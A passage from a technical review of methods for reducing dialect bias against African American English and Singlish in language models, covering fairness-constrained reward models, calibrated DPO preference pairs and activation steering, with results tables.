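Choi and colleagues also prove that if two policies start from the same model and train by reinforcement learning with the same β, the one trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as the one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the two could be equally unfair. The main experiments used the reward model only to score or select answers, so they don't show what reinforcement learning would do.

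The requirement could also miss a dialect penalty. Suppose people preferred the SAE reply in every pair, whoever had written the prompt. A reward model could predict these preferences equally well for AAE users and everyone else, and so meet the requirement while giving AAE replies much lower scores.

A version for dialect could instead require matched AAE and SAE replies to get the same average score. But large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a judge takes 0.3 points off half of the AAE replies and adds 0.3 to the other half, the average gap is zero. At a β of 0.1, the odds formula predicts that AAE would still rise from 10% of replies to about 53%, and nearly all of those AAE replies would be the kind that gains points. A developer would therefore need to limit the gap for each feature, or even for each matched pair.

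Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to treat two texts alike if they differ only in a sensitive attribute. Kondapally and colleagues applied it to dialect, so their work is more directly relevant here than the tests on demographic groups. However, making a judge's ratings more equal doesn't by itself show that a chatbot trained against that judge would keep using AAE.

The quality of the pairs also matters. In some of the tweet pairs described earlier, the AAE version contains more swearing, so a judge trained to rate both versions equally might become more tolerant of swearing as well as of AAE.

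### Preference pairs that teach a model when to use dialect

In the preference-training experiment described earlier, pairs that simply favored dialect also led the model to use it with people who wrote in SAE. *Answering in the User's Variety* tries to prevent this with *calibrated accommodation pairs*. Software turns a model's SAE reply into two dialect versions. The matched version uses dialect features about as often as the user does, and at most 1.25 times as often. The heavy version uses them in every sentence.

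| Purpose of the pair | User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage too little dialect | AAE or Singlish | Matched | SAE |
| Discourage too much dialect | AAE or Singlish | Matched | Heavy |
| Keep dialect out of replies to SAE users | SAE | SAE | Heavy |

Half of the added pairs discourage using too little dialect, and each of the other two kinds makes up a quarter. Kou and colleagues added 60,000 of these pairs to 120,000 ordinary ones, trained the smallest OLMo 2 model on them with DPO, and tested it on 300 new requests in each variety. The table compares this model with a control, trained on pairs of SAE replies, and with the earlier model, trained on pairs that always favored dialect.

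| Measure | Control | Always favor dialect | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio on features left out of the added pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| AAE features in replies, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singlish features in replies, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words in replies to SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
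| The same, after "Please answer in Standard English" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Calibrated pairs raised the convergence ratio by 0.173 over the control, four times the gain from the earlier pairs, and added almost no dialect for SAE users. Part of that advantage came from a formatting fix in the software that made the pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the earlier pairs with the corrected software, the ratio rose by 0.201, but the model then used Singlish features at more than ten times the user's rate.

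The gain of 0.173 combines AAE and Singlish, so it may overstate the improvement for AAE. The model used the AAE features in the added pairs at only 17% of the user's rate, no better than with the earlier pairs. One likely reason is that only 39% of the matched replies came within 25% of the user's rate. Many replies had too few sentences that the software could change.

The researchers had set five criteria before seeing any results. The model passed those for a minimum gain and for following instructions in general, but it failed the other three:

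- **Calibration.** The model's rate of dialect features had to be closer to the user's than with the earlier pairs. For AAE it wasn't. For Singlish it seemed to be, but the earlier runs varied too much to be sure.
- **Tracking.** When a user wrote with more Singlish features, the model had to add more too, and more steeply than the earlier model did. For each extra feature in the user's writing, it added 0.19, compared with 3.61 for the earlier model.
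- **Requests for SAE.** The model could not use more dialect than the control when asked to answer in Standard English, but it did.

The tracking criterion was poor because even a model that matched its users perfectly would have failed it. Such a model would add one feature for each extra feature in the request, compared with the earlier model's 3.61. Ignoring a request for SAE is a more serious fault, since many AAE speakers prefer SAE replies from a chatbot.

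Kou and colleagues also removed each kind of pair in turn. Without the pairs that discourage too much dialect, the gain rose to 0.583, but the model used 7.36 more dialect features per 100 words than the control when asked for SAE. Without the pairs for SAE users, the gain nearly disappeared, at 0.008. So examples of when not to use dialect seem necessary for the model to learn when to use it.

Supervised fine-tuning on the matched replies produced no gain and lowered the instruction-following score by 5.9 points. A model might still be able to learn mirroring by imitation, because the researchers followed this fine-tuning with DPO on the control's pairs of SAE replies, which may have removed what the model had learned.

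The method did much less for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where the gain was 0.017. This was below the required minimum of 0.02 and far below the 0.154 from pairs that always favored dialect. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in Qwen3-8B but all the parameters of OLMo 2. The weak result could come from this difference in training method, the model's size or its earlier training.

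Training on preference pairs also does not correct a biased judge, so later training against that judge could undo the mirroring the model learned from the pairs. The pairs would be more useful if the developer also corrected the judge.

### Steering the model while it writes

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity during use without changing its parameters. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested it on the six open models that continued AAE tweets in the experiment described earlier. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden states for 7,000 matched pairs, subtracted the SAE state from the AAE state in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction from SAE toward AAE.

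To find the layers that matter most, they added random noise to a model's representation of AAE words and then restored one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoration did most to increase the model's preference for an AAE ending. During use, they changed the hidden state h at each of those layers:

new h = h + s × w × v

Here v is the dialect direction, w is larger for layers with a stronger effect, and s sets the overall strength. The researchers chose s separately for each model.

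The table compares steering with few-shot prompting and fine-tuning by how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, on 2,000 new pairs. The few-shot prompt gave the model four solved examples in which the correct ending matched the dialect of the beginning. The fine-tuned model was trained on dialect-matched endings.

| Model | Unchanged | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
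|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |

Steering added 18 to 24 percentage points, about twice as much as fine-tuning. It also made the models' sentiment labels depend less on dialect. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%.

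The comparison with prompting is less convincing. A written instruction added only 2 to 6 points, but the instruction was to treat the dialects as equivalent and consider only the meaning, not to continue in the writer's dialect. Since OLMo 2 could write AAE when told to use it by name, a more direct prompt might have worked better.

Steering also looks weaker on the probability-based bias score described earlier. The score fell by only 7% to 21%, so most of the measured preference for SAE remained. The choice of layers explains only part of the improvement. For Phi-4, steering the selected layers reduced the score from 60.6 to 48.2, while steering four random layers reduced it to 52.4.

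In a test of the models' own writing, three AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings written in AAE, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered text in 9.8%, with the rest tied. They found the AAE exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the unsteered ones, so steering did more than add dialect features. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies improves the models' AAE in the judgment of AAE speakers. All three raters belonged to the research team, so independent raters would make the evidence stronger.

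Steering did little harm to most of the models' handling of SAE. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3 Medium. At the chosen strengths, scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. Steering did more damage at the highest strength, where Phi-4 selected the SAE ending after an SAE beginning only 68.1% of the time, down from 89.1%.

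Steering a model requires access to its internal activations, so users of most commercial chatbots would need the company to offer it as an option. The company would also have to decide when to steer the model, because continuing someone's tweet in AAE is different from answering their question in AAE.

Steering might help a model that has stopped using AAE but can still write it. If training against a biased classifier has damaged that ability, pushing the hidden states toward AAE might produce only a poor imitation. Researchers could test this by steering the models from the biased runs proposed in the previous section and asking AAE speakers to rate the output.
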